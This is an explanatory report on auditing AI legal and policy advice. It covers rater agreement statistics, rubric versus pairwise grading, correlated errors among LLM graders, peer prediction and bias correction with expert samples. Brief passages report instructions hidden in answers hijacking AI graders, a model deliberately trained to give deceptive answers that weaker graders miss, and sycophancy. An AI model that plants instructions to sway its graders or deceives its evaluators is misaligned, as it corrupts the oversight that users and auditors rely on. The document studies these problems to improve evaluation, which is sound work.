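In this invented example, two lawyers have each read 100 memos:

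| | Second lawyer: defensible | Second lawyer: not defensible |
|---|---|---|
| First lawyer: defensible | 80 | 10 |
| First lawyer: not defensible | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 85 memos, which sounds high. But the first lawyer approved 90 per cent of the memos and the second 85 per cent, so they would often have agreed even if they had picked at random at those rates. The expected agreement by chance is 0.90 × 0.85 for approvals plus 0.10 × 0.15 for rejections, or 0.78. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that they actually achieved:

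κ = (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) = 0.32.

The low figure makes sense, because both lawyers rejected only 5 of the 20 memos that at least one of them rejected. Kappa also depends on the mix of memos. If the two lawyers had both approved 45 and both rejected 40, with the same 15 disagreements, kappa would have been 0.70. An auditor should therefore publish the whole table and be cautious about comparing kappas from different sets of answers.

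For scores on a scale, researchers usually report the intraclass correlation, or ICC. This is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers, as opposed to differences between the raters and random error. Say that one lawyer gives five memos 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and another gives them 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. An ordinary correlation would be a perfect 1, because they rank the memos identically. But the second lawyer is always two points harsher. The memos' average scores have a variance of 2.5 and the lawyers' average scores have a variance of 2, so

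ICC = 2.5 / (2.5 + 2) = 0.56.

This version of the ICC counts it as disagreement when one expert grades more harshly than another. That is right for deciding whether a memo deserves a pass, but unnecessarily strict if the auditor only wants to know which memo is better.

How much agreement to expect depends on the question. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, Lee, On and colleagues (2025) had two groups of Korean lawyers check AI answers against the issues and conclusions in real court judgments. They used only cases where the law dictated the outcome, and the lawyers reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87. (Alpha is similar to kappa but also works with scores and more than two raters.) Nagl describes a study of Thai bar exam essays in which three examiners reached only 0.36 overall, but 0.75 where the grading rules were explicit. The Korean lawyers were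 comparing answers with a key, so their high agreement is weak evidence of how far they would agree on a contested question.

### Rubrics against pairs

The auditor also has to decide whether the raters score each answer against a rubric (a list of criteria fixed in advance) or compare two answers and pick the better one.

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared rubric scoring with pairwise judgement on 30 legal tasks, such as rewriting an indemnification clause in a client's favour. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels of quality by instructing it to be excellent, good or intermediate in six respects, including precision and nuance. Fifty-one practising lawyers then gave 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise judgements.

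The researchers wanted to see which method would recover the intended order. They averaged the rubric scores for each level. For the pairs they used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each level a strength θ, such that the chance of a lawyer preferring level a to level b is

e^θₐ / (e^θₐ + e^θ_b).

For each task, they then compared the resulting order with the intended one, using a rank correlation that is 1 for an identical order and −1 for a reversed one. The correlation averaged 0.908 for pairs and 0.150 for rubrics. Judging pairs was also quicker, taking a median of 1.9 minutes per judgement compared with 4.7 for a rubric score.

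The gap is much smaller for single judgements. Lawyers picked the answer that was meant to be better in 66.9 per cent of pairs, while its rubric score was higher in 54.2 per cent. The correlation for pairs is so high because it pools about 17 judgements on each pair of levels in each task. If each judgement had an independent 67 per cent chance of matching the intended order, a majority of 17 would match it about 93 per cent of the time. An auditor with only one or two lawyers per answer can expect a rate closer to 67 per cent.

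The lawyers may also have been responding partly to length rather than quality. The better answers were nearly always longer, so a program that picked the longer answer would have matched the intended order 99.3 per cent of the time and beaten every method in the study. Yang and colleagues then had the model rewrite the weaker answers to be longer than the excellent ones, and asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again. The excellent answers' win rate fell from 70.3 to 43.7 per cent. If length had helped those answers before as much as it hurt them afterwards, it accounted for half of that drop, or 13.3 points, which is about two thirds of their original 20.3-point lead over chance. This isn't a clean measure of bias, because the longer rewrites may also have been better in substance. But it suggests that the lawyers' preferences were a less pure measure of quality than 0.908 implies.

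The rubrics may have been unusually poor. They came from Harvey, a company that sells legal AI, and Nagl points out that nobody had validated them against graded answers. In about three quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria, better and worse answers received the same points. The prompts also raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas a real memo may be strong on analysis and careless about wording. A grader can record that mixture with a rubric but not with a single preference.

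### The case for rubrics

A pairwise judgement shows only which of two memos is better, so one wins even if both overlook the filing deadline. It also records no reason that anyone could contest. If a rater using a rubric marks that a memo ignored a contrary ruling, the developer can point to the paragraph that discusses it, and the auditor can correct the score. Nagl argues for rubrics in legal exams mainly for this reason, while accepting that pairwise comparison recovered the order better in *JudgmentBench*. Rubrics can also reduce disagreement between graders. In one German mock exam Nagl describes, the spread between graders was 2.94 points on an 18-point scale with a marking scheme and 5.25 without one.

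A rubric for contested questions has to allow for answers its author wouldn't have given. Nagl gives an example that fits the engineer's memo. Suppose the rubric gives four points for discussing whether the clause is valid and six for discussing whether it covers the new job. A memo that defensibly concludes that the clause is void may not need to discuss the second issue. Marking it out of ten would penalize a sound answer, but marking it out of four would let a short memo earn full marks for less work. The auditor has to choose a rule before scoring starts, and the simplest is to give credit for arguments instead of conclusions and write separate criteria for each defensible route.

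The rubric should also list the mistakes that fail an answer regardless of what else it gets right. Nagl cites a Polish exam in which the official committee gave three AI-written judgments between 8 and 37 points out of 100 and failed them for fundamental errors. An AI grader given the committee's criteria scored them between 85 and 90.

An auditor can use both methods. Raters could first say whether each memo is defensible, giving a reason for every rejection, and then pick the better of two memos that passed. The first step shows whether the advice is fit to use, and the second compares two versions of a system with little effort.

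### Raters with different standards

Training raters on a common rubric doesn't always make them agree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 AI answers to invented messages from people with mental health problems. They rated each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, after a 90-minute session in which they discussed the scales and practised. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single rater ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the factors. A common convention treats anything below 0.40 as poor.

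The experts disagreed most about answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts. For both, their ratings were an average of 0.60 points from the panel's mean. They disagreed least about answers on ADHD, where the average was 0.46. The difference is modest, but it means the experts agreed least where mistakes are most dangerous.

The ICC was lowest for "boundaries", which covers whether the answer was clear about an AI system's limits. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. Of the 170 answers that Expert A gave a 4, Expert C gave 163 a 2. In interviews afterwards, Expert C said that to earn a high mark, an answer had to explicitly remind the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Expert A thought it was enough for an answer not to pose as therapy and to suggest professional help. The three also had different general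 priorities. Expert A looked first for anything that could hurt the user, Expert B for whether the user would go on to seek help, and Expert C for whether the answer suited the user's culture and circumstances.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that these are coherent clinical philosophies and that the disagreement would remain after more training, which might only teach the raters to conform.

A stricter rubric could have produced near-perfect agreement on boundaries by asking whether each answer says that it comes from an AI. But whoever wrote that criterion would have settled the dispute in Expert C's favour before anyone rated an answer.

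A panel of three psychiatrists is too small to show how common each philosophy is, and people's explanations of their own ratings may be tidier than the process that produced them. A low ICC can also occur when the answers are similar in quality, because there is little variation for raters to agree on. These limitations don't account for a gap as consistent as the one on boundaries.

### When experts analyse the same data

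Policy advice rests more on data than legal advice does, but experts can still reach different answers from the same data. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams of social scientists the same international survey data and the same hypothesis, that immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams' estimates ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones. The design choices that the researchers tracked for each team's tests explained very little of the variation. Inexperience is an unlikely explanation, since 83 per cent of the participants had taught courses on data analysis.

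Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that the teams were not all testing the same thing. They could choose between measures of immigration and among six measures of support, covering subjects such as pensions, healthcare and housing. Immigration might well affect support for some of these but not others. In *Reply to Engzell* (2023), Breznau and Rinke answer that they wanted to imitate the usual situation, in which researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it.

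"Rent caps reduce supply" is as loose as the hypothesis the teams received, so the auditor should tell the panel which buildings, years and measure of supply the brief's claim refers to. If competent economists still reach different estimates, a brief that reports only one of them omits information the council needs.

Asking panel members about their politics takes little effort and is worth doing, but an auditor shouldn't assume that the answers will explain why the members disagree. Borjas and Breznau, in *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, report that teams in favour of immigration found it had more positive effects on support for social programmes, and teams against it found more negative ones. They published a later version as *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (2026), but a comment on that article, *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological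 Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, traces the association to a coding error.

### How many raters

When raters disagree, averaging more of them gives a steadier score. The Spearman–Brown formula says how much steadier. If one rater has a reliability of r, the average of k raters has a reliability of

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

By Nagl's count, Klein and Hart had 17 professors, whose grades had an ICC of 0.58. The formula gives 17 × 0.58 / (1 + 16 × 0.58) = 9.86 / 10.28 = 0.96, which is the reliability Klein and Hart report for the average grade.

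Turned round, the formula gives the number of raters needed to reach a target:

k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R)).

To reach a reliability of 0.8, the auditor needs three raters if the ICC is 0.58. If the ICC is 0.2, which is within the psychiatrists' range, the auditor needs 0.8 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.2) = 16 raters. The auditor would need 42 for the boundaries factor, which has an ICC of 0.087.

A reliability of 0.8 means that a second panel of 16, recruited in the same way, would give average scores that correlate with the first panel's at about 0.8. It does not mean that either panel is right. Suppose half of all psychiatrists shared Expert A's standard on boundaries and half shared Expert C's. Expert A's average mark was 3.8 and Expert C's was 2.1, so a large panel's average would very reliably be about 3.0, which reflects neither standard. Adding raters also averages out only their individual quirks,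 not the tendencies they share. The professors' average grade, for example, was extremely stable but still rose with the length of the answer.

### What to report instead of one score

Suppose nine employment lawyers read 100 of the AI system's memos and vote on whether each is defensible:

| Votes | Memos |
|---|---|
| At least seven say defensible | 70 |
| Neither side has seven votes | 18 |
| At least seven say not defensible | 12 |

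The auditor can report that 12 per cent of the memos fell outside the defensible range and that the panel was split on another 18 per cent. With only 100 memos in the sample, the system's overall rate of memos outside the range could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 20 per cent. An average score of 7 out of 10 would not have shown any of this, because 100 mediocre memos could have the same average as 88 good ones and 12 very bad ones.

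The split memos need a second breakdown, by who voted which way. If employers' lawyers accepted nearly all of them and employees' lawyers rejected nearly all, the system may lean towards employers. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their approach before they start, so the auditor can report the ratings for each approach separately. They also suggest sending cases with heavy disagreement to a human.

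Finally, the auditor should check whether the user was told that the question was contested. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, describe how a language model can use one legitimate meaning of a term without mentioning the others. One of their examples is a school district in Iowa that used ChatGPT to screen its library for books depicting "sex acts". They accept that a model often has to pick one meaning to be useful. But a company that reads "the ban is unreasonable" in its memo should be told if courts apply different tests of reasonableness.

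To measure this, the auditor can have the lawyers answer each question before they see any memos. Say they split on 60 questions and agree on 40. If the system warns the user that 33 of those 60 are contested, it has disclosed 55 per cent of the disagreements. The auditor should also count warnings on the other 40 questions, because a system that called every question contested would score 100 per cent on the first measure without helping users.

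### Who pays for the panel

If 16 lawyers scored 100 memos at the median pace for rubrics in *JudgmentBench*, they would need about 126 hours in total. Yang and colleagues valued time from large law firms at $1,000 an hour and time from lawyers recruited through the data company Snorkel AI at $125. At those rates, the panel would cost between about $16,000 and $126,000. The cost also recurs because, as Guha, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *There is no free benchmark*, the right answer to a question about eviction can differ between counties and change from year to year.

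Guha and colleagues say that all the organisations that could pay have drawbacks. Companies that sell legal AI have the money and skills, but also an interest in choosing questions that suit their products. After Magesh and colleagues found that a Thomson Reuters tool hallucinated on a third of their questions, the company replied that its own tests showed an error rate of about 10 per cent. The difference may be due to the questions, but outsiders can't check because the company did not publish its own. Law firms know how lawyers use the tools, but they compete with one another, so they have reason to keep good information to themselves.

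Academics are more independent, but they are short of money and often can't access the products. They are also usually expected to publish their questions, which developers can then train on. Journal editors are less interested in the fifth run of a test than in the first. Government bodies have a duty to the public but seldom have the expertise.

An auditor who commissions a panel should disclose the panel's commercial ties, which can exist even in academic work. For *JudgmentBench*, Harvey supplied the tasks and rubrics, Snorkel AI recruited 40 of the 51 lawyers, and each company had an employee among the authors. The main result was unfavorable to Harvey's rubrics, so there is no obvious sign that Harvey's involvement biased it.

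Guha and colleagues suggest three arrangements for different budgets. With a large budget, one independent body could regularly run tests on questions it keeps private, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has done for facial recognition since 1994. With a smaller one, a consortium could share the work, with public bodies choosing the tasks, academics designing the tests, and law firms supplying money and raters. With very little money, a funder could give small grants to test the tools used by people who can't afford a lawyer, in areas such as housing, bankruptcy and child custody. These people are the least able to check the advice themselves.

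## Estimating accuracy from raters without an answer key

When questions have right answers that nobody has looked up, an auditor can sometimes estimate how often each rater is right from how often the raters agree. This requires a strong assumption about the raters' mistakes.

Suppose two lawyers and the AI system answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain kind of contract must be in writing. The correct answer is "yes" for half of the questions and "no" for the rest, and each rater is wrong equally often on both kinds. The raters err independently, so learning that Lawyer A got a question wrong doesn't make it more likely that Lawyer B did too.

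Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are a and b, the share of questions on which they agree is

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

It is easier to work with a rater's lead over guessing, c = 2a − 1, which is 0 for a coin flip and 1 for a perfect rater. Doubling the agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives the product of the two raters' leads:

| Pair | Agreement | Product of leads |
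|---|---|---|
| Lawyer A and Lawyer B | 74% | 0.48 |
| Lawyer A and the AI system | 66% | 0.32 |
| Lawyer B and the AI system | 62% | 0.24 |

Lawyer A's lead appears in the first two products, so multiplying them and dividing by the third cancels the other two leads and leaves Lawyer A's lead squared: 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. Lawyer A's lead is therefore 0.8, and the accuracy is 90 per cent. The same steps, which don't require the auditor to know any of the correct answers, give 80 per cent for Lawyer B and 70 per cent for the AI system.

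These estimates are noisy. Lawyer A's estimated accuracy of 90 per cent is uncertain by about 5 percentage points either way with 1,000 questions, and by about 15 with 100. The auditor also has to assume that the raters do better than chance, because raters with accuracies of 10, 20 and 30 per cent would agree with each other exactly as often.

Dawid and Skene published a more general method in 1979 that allows more than two possible answers, and raters who are better at recognising some answers than others. A computer first treats the majority's answer to each question as correct and estimates every rater's error rates from that. It then uses those error rates to recalculate how likely each answer is, giving more weight to accurate raters, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change. If Lawyer A says yes while Lawyer B and the AI system say no, a majority vote gives no. At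 the accuracies above, the odds are 9 for yes against 4 × 2.33 = 9.33 for no, so the two answers are almost equally likely.

In 1980 Hui and Walter showed that two raters can be enough if they rate two groups of items. Their work was on diagnostic tests, but the groups could be memos from an old and a new version of an AI system. For each group, the auditor records how often both raters approve a memo, how often only the first does and how often only the second does. That makes six independent figures for estimating six unknowns: two error rates for each rater and the share of sound memos in each group. The groups must contain different shares of sound memos. Each rater's error rates must also be the same in both groups, which they won't be if the new version's mistakes are harder to spot.

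### When raters share a blind spot

Now suppose both lawyers learned part of the subject from the same outdated textbook. Their accuracies are still 90 and 80 per cent, but they are both wrong on 8 per cent of the questions, instead of the 2 per cent expected if their errors were independent. Their agreement with each other rises from 74 to 86 per cent, but each lawyer's agreement with the AI system stays the same.

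The product of the lawyers' leads is now 0.72, so the formula gives 0.72 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.96 for the square of Lawyer A's lead, which implies an accuracy of about 99 per cent. Lawyer B's estimate rises to 87 per cent and the AI system's falls to 66 per cent. The formula makes the lawyers look more accurate and the AI system less accurate because the lawyers share mistakes that the AI system doesn't make.

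The auditor can't detect the problem from the three agreement rates alone, since three accuracies can fit them perfectly. A fourth rater who hasn't read the textbook can help. If that rater is 75 per cent accurate, estimating Lawyer A's accuracy from the AI system and the fourth rater, without Lawyer B, gives 90 per cent, which conflicts with the 99 per cent estimated from the original three. But if all four raters had used the textbook, their agreement rates might not show a conflict.

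The method also assumes that each question has a right answer. A question such as whether a clause is "unreasonable" may not have one. Suppose the two lawyers agree on such questions because they belong to the same school of thought. If the agreement rates were again 86, 66 and 62 per cent, the formula would still give Lawyer A an accuracy of 99 per cent.

### Language models make the same mistakes

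AI graders can cheaply supply as many ratings as these methods need, but evidence suggests that their errors are not independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. The models' majority vote was right on 72 per cent of 1,000 items, whereas independent graders with the same error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, although fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

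Kohli converts this into an effective number of votes. If n graders' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. With nine graders and a correlation of 0.391, that is 2.2. At the same correlation, even an endless supply of graders would be worth only about 2.6. The formula describes how much the average rating would wobble, so it doesn't mean that any two graders could replace the nine.

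Kohli also tried Dawid and Skene's method and a simpler weighting by accuracy on the votes. Neither recovered more than 11 per cent of the lost accuracy, even with access to the answer key. People often disagree about these sentence pairs, though, so some of the shared "errors" may be readings that a minority of people would defend.

Using more accurate models as raters may make their errors more correlated. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on picking the better of two answers. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were worth about 1.4 independent votes. They also tested ten graders made from five weaker open models, each run with two prompt styles. Those graders' errors had a correlation of only 0.21, so the ten were worth 3.5 independent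 votes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that more accurate models are more likely to choose the same wrong answer.

The benefit of using graders from different companies is less clear. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data, found that errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Its 21 grader configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes, but together they beat every individual grader. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between leading models from the same company and from different ones. They found that mixing strong and weak models helped more, since the errors of the two groups had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five weaker models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of votes, from 1.9 to 3.8. On that dataset, however, a majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok alone was more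 accurate than the mixed panel's.

In law, too, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, even though for 98.4 per cent of the questions at least one of the 15 was right.

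Ignoring the correlation also makes small differences look certain. Suppose ten AI graders compare two legal AI systems on 100 questions. An auditor who treats their judgments as 1,000 independent votes will often find a statistically significant difference where counting each question once would find none. This happened in up to 28 per cent of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons.

### Peer prediction

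Statistical corrections take the raters' answers as given. Peer prediction tries to make the answers more honest by changing what raters are paid for.

Paying raters for agreeing with each other would be a mistake, because it can reward them for misreporting their opinions. Suppose everyone expects 20 per cent of employment lawyers to call a certain clause void. A lawyer who reads the clause and thinks it is void treats that opinion as some evidence of what others will think, and now expects 40 per cent to call it void. The other 60 per cent will probably say "valid", so if the auditor pays for matching another lawyer's answer, this lawyer is more likely to be paid for saying "valid" too.

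Peer prediction instead pays for how much a lawyer's answer improves a forecast of somebody else's. The score is

log P(the other's answer, given this lawyer's answer) − log P(the other's answer).

If the lawyer honestly says "void", the forecast that the other lawyer will say "void" rises from 20 to 40 per cent. The lawyer's expected score is 0.4 × log(0.4/0.2) + 0.6 × log(0.6/0.8), or about 0.10. If the lawyer says "valid" instead, the forecast for "void" falls to 15 per cent, and the expected score is about −0.08. The lawyer scores higher on average by being honest, even though most colleagues will probably disagree.

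This works if the other raters are honest and everyone shares the same expectations about how raters' answers correlate. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, call the need for shared expectations the biggest barrier to using the method in practice. They prove that honesty is still approximately the best strategy when expectations differ, if there are many participants and many forecasters, all drawn from the same population. Their theorems don't cover raters who collude.

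Qiu and colleagues tested the method on about 37,000 questions from 85 fields, including law. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, using a model about one sixtieth of its size as the forecaster. This recovered most of the lost accuracy without showing the model any correct answers.

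They also compared how well peer prediction and ordinary AI grading distinguish honest answers from deceptive ones. AI graders did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times the forecaster's size. That would be useful to an auditor who has no grader as capable as the system under audit. However, the questions all had known answers, which the researchers hid during scoring, so the results provide little evidence about contested questions. The models were also small and old by current standards.

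An auditor of a finished product also can't rely on the incentive argument, because a high score doesn't affect the AI system unless its developer trained it on such scores. Without that training, the score is a statistic that may or may not track accuracy. It did in Qiu and colleagues' tests, where larger models generally scored higher, including models that had not been trained on the scores.

*Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) uses a simpler version that needs only written answers. An AI model classifies pairs of responses by whether both are about the same source, such as the same document. If it correctly classifies 80 per cent of the matching pairs and 70 per cent of the mismatched ones, the score is 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5. Responses are harder to match when a system distorts or omits the source's content.

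Robertson and Koyejo tried to fool this test by manipulating the responses. They measured how well it then separated faithful responses from problematic ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.70 to 0.77, compared with 0.54 to 0.67 for AI models asked to judge quality. But the test measures how much information about the source survives, not whether the advice is good. Two systems that quoted the same irrelevant statute might look informative because their responses overlap.

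### The Bayesian truth serum

The psychologist Drazen Prelec introduced a related method, the Bayesian truth serum, in 2004. Each rater gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The rater earns points for an accurate prediction and for choosing an answer that turns out to be more common than the raters predicted.

Suppose 30 per cent of lawyers call the clause void, but the average prediction, which the method calculates as a geometric mean, was 20 per cent. Lawyers who said "void" score log(0.3/0.2), or about 0.41, and those who said "valid" score log(0.7/0.8), or about −0.13. The minority scores higher because its view was more common than predicted.

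Raters can expect honest answers to score best because they reasonably treat their own opinion as a sample of what others think. A lawyer who considers the clause void will expect that view to be more common than other lawyers predict, and will therefore expect "void" to score better. As in peer prediction, the argument assumes that raters start from shared expectations and that the other raters are honest. It also requires a large group.

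*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) applies the method to training language models not to flatter users, and cites two conditions that Prelec said would weaken it. The first is that people already know how opinion divides, so their own views add little to their predictions. The second is that people give the same answer for different reasons, so they can infer less about each other from sharing it. Both conditions are common in law, where surveys and published opinions show how the profession divides, and two lawyers may call a clause void for unrelated reasons.

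The paper also describes a problem specific to training, in which a model's answers can all collapse onto one option while its predictions remain spread out. If every answer is "void" and the average prediction for "void" is 60 per cent, each answer scores log(1/0.6), or about 0.51. Uniform answers therefore get a good score whether or not the clause is void.

### AI graders as cheap, biased raters

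Most auditors who use AI graders simply ask them for a rating, which is reasonable if they treat the grader like a cheap human rater with known faults. The first requirement is that a grader give the same rating when it grades the same advice twice. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) had AI models referee moves in a wargame, then repeated the rulings with the same dice rolls. When the models could only adjust a difficulty set by the rulebook, 3 to 6 per cent of outcomes changed. When they set the difficulty themselves, 14 to 16 per cent changed. Epstein measured stability, not correctness, and hasn't yet tested whether rubric grading behaves the same way. Still, the result favours giving graders a fixed standard to start from.

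AI graders are poor at noticing omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, made pairs of medical notes that differed by one planted error. The graders scored the flawed note lower in 79 to 94 per cent of pairs when the error was a false or altered statement, but in only 50 to 63 per cent when it was a missing fact. Guessing would give 50 per cent. AI graders would probably have similar trouble with a legal memo that omits a contrary ruling.

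Rewording the instructions or adding votes didn't solve this. The model did better when it first listed the facts in the doctor-patient conversation and then checked the note for each one. One version found 36.9 per cent of the notes with omissions, which is still low, and raised false alarms on 6.2 per cent of the complete ones. Fox, the lead author, works for the company Composo. For the memo, an auditor could have the grader list the issues in the case file before it reads the advice.

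Less is known about how AI graders treat defensible answers that differ from the model answer. Nagl found no study that had deliberately tested this in law. The closest evidence comes from the Thai bar exam study. On points the official marking rules did not cover, 22 of 26 AI graders gave scores in or near the range that most of the human examiners favoured, and none reproduced the minority's defensible reading. Instructions hidden in an answer can also sway AI graders. In one study Nagl cites, they succeeded in 56.9 per cent of attempts on graders that used rubrics.

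### How far AI graders agree with lawyers

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and found that AI graders often agree moderately or strongly with medical experts, but that agreement varies a lot between tasks. The same is true in law. Nagl collected the figures in the table. Weighted kappa counts large differences in marks more heavily than small ones.

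| Task and instructions | AI grader with humans | Humans with each other |
|---|---|---|
| German public-law exams, with sample solution and marking scheme | Weighted kappa 0.91 | Weighted kappa 0.91 |
| German criminal-law exams, with the same aids | Weighted kappa 0.60 | Not reported |
| US legal research, with lawyers' yes-or-no criteria | Kappa 0.71–0.73 | Kappa 0.64 |
| Chinese legal questions, with experts' yes-or-no criteria | Kappa 0.59 | Not reported |
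| Legal questions, with only a general instruction to judge correctness | Correlation 0.02–0.08 | Agreement 0.77 |

The instructions given to raters greatly affect agreement. Without a sample solution or marking scheme, agreement on the German exams fell to 0.58 in public law and 0.31 in criminal law. But good criteria are expensive. The Chinese figure comes from *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for which legal experts wrote 12,337 criteria covering 649 questions. The annotation cost about $154,000, including questions the researchers later dropped.

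In the US study, the AI graders seem to agree with lawyers more often than the lawyers agree with each other. Nagl warns that the two figures aren't comparable, because the researchers compared the graders with the majority view of three lawyers but compared the lawyers with each other one to one. Suppose three lawyers and an AI grader are each right 80 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions, and err independently. Any two of the lawyers will agree 68 per cent of the time. The majority of the three will be right about 90 per cent of the time, so the grader will agree with the majority about 74 per cent of the time and look better than a lawyer, although it is equally accurate.

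### Validating a grader when several ratings are right

Auditors usually check an AI grader by asking people to rate some answers, taking the most common rating as correct and counting how often the grader matches it. This can lead them to choose the wrong grader if more than one rating is reasonable.

Suppose lawyers must rate 100 memos as either defensible or not defensible. Sixty are clear. For the other 40, which are borderline, either rating is reasonable, and the lawyers choose "not defensible" because they do so whenever they are in doubt. Grader A does the same but gets 10 of the clear memos wrong. Grader B rates all the clear memos correctly and calls the borderline ones defensible. Grader A matches the lawyers on 90 memos and Grader B on only 60, even though only Grader A gave any unreasonable ratings.

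In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) propose asking raters to tick every rating they consider reasonable. In the example, Grader B would then score 100 and Grader A 90. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, they found that the usual method selected graders that performed up to 31 per cent worse than those their method selected. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), gave 34 per cent, from one task, rating the toxicity of online comments.

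Some developers settle such disagreements before they reach the grader. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Forum AI builds AI graders from experts' standards. When its experts disagree for good reasons, the company asks a larger group, and if that group can't agree either, the majority decides. The resulting grader came close to the experts' consensus on the neutrality of news answers, with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.86 out of 1. But a grader that learns from majority votes will mark a defensible minority view as an error, so an auditor of contested advice should ask for the original votes.

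### Correcting a large AI-graded sample with a small expert one

An auditor doesn't need an unbiased grader if experts can measure its bias. Prediction-powered inference combines many AI ratings with a few expert ones. Suppose an AI grader reads 10,000 memos and calls 82 per cent of them defensible. The auditor picks 200 of these at random and gives them to lawyers, who don't see the grader's ratings:

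| | Lawyers: defensible | Lawyers: not defensible |
|---|---|---|
| AI grader: defensible | 144 | 22 |
| AI grader: not defensible | 6 | 28 |

The grader approved 166 of the 200 memos (83 per cent) and the lawyers approved 150 (75 per cent), so the grader was too generous by 8 percentage points. Subtracting that from its rate on the full set gives

82 − 8 = 74 per cent.

The combined estimate has a margin of error of about 5 points. The lawyers' 200 ratings alone would have given 75 per cent with a margin of 6 points, and lawyers would have had to read about 275 memos to match the combined estimate's precision. The AI grader's figure of 82 per cent has a margin of less than 1 point, but that margin covers only sampling error. More AI ratings would make the figure more precise without bringing it any closer to the lawyers' view.

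A bad grader saves less work, but the method still works because the comparison with the lawyers measures how bad the grader is. In a refined version, the auditor gives the AI ratings less weight when they correlate poorly with the lawyers' ratings. With the right weight in this example, the 200 ratings would be as informative as about 310.

The lawyers must read a random sample, because if they choose the memos that look interesting, the 8-point correction may not apply to the rest. The auditor should also draw a new sample whenever the AI system or the grader changes, since a newer system may make mistakes that are harder for the grader to detect.

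Kohli reports that Dorner and colleagues proved in 2025 that no method of this kind can cut the number of expert ratings by more than half if the grader is no more capable than the model it grades. This is because such a grader makes about as many mistakes as it is supposed to find. Suppose a model gets 10 answers in 100 wrong, and a grader flags all ten but also flags ten good answers. The grader has the same error rate as the model. With the best weighting and unlimited AI ratings, it would cut the number of expert ratings by 44 per cent. This limit matters most for the strongest models, because an auditor may have no better model to grade them with.

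The correction also treats the lawyers' ratings as correct, including any mistakes they share. If they had to give each borderline memo a single rating, the result will depend on how they chose between plausible ratings. This is why Guerdan and colleagues warn that prediction-powered inference can mislead in such cases.

### What the methods estimate on contested questions

If economists vote on whether tenants' security matters more than new flats, Dawid and Skene's method will still produce an accuracy for each of them, but it will measure how closely each economist follows the panel's most common view. Suppose five of nine lawyers act for employers, four act for employees, and the two sides disagree about every memo. The method will rate the employers' lawyers as accurate. If an employees' lawyer replaces one of them, it will rate the employees' lawyers as accurate instead.

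Agreement with a consensus can still be worth measuring, as long as the auditor doesn't call it accuracy. Anthropologists have used similar mathematics since the 1980s to estimate how well people know the shared beliefs of their culture, where the consensus is what the researcher wants to find. An auditor might likewise want to know how close an AI system is to mainstream legal opinion.

Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum can help an auditor collect frank opinions, because they can reward a lawyer for stating an unpopular view. Peer prediction scores measure how much an answer reveals about other raters' opinions, and truth serum scores measure how much more common a view is than raters expected, but neither measures who is right. Both methods also assume that raters share expectations, which is least likely when they belong to rival schools of thought, as they often do on contested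 questions.

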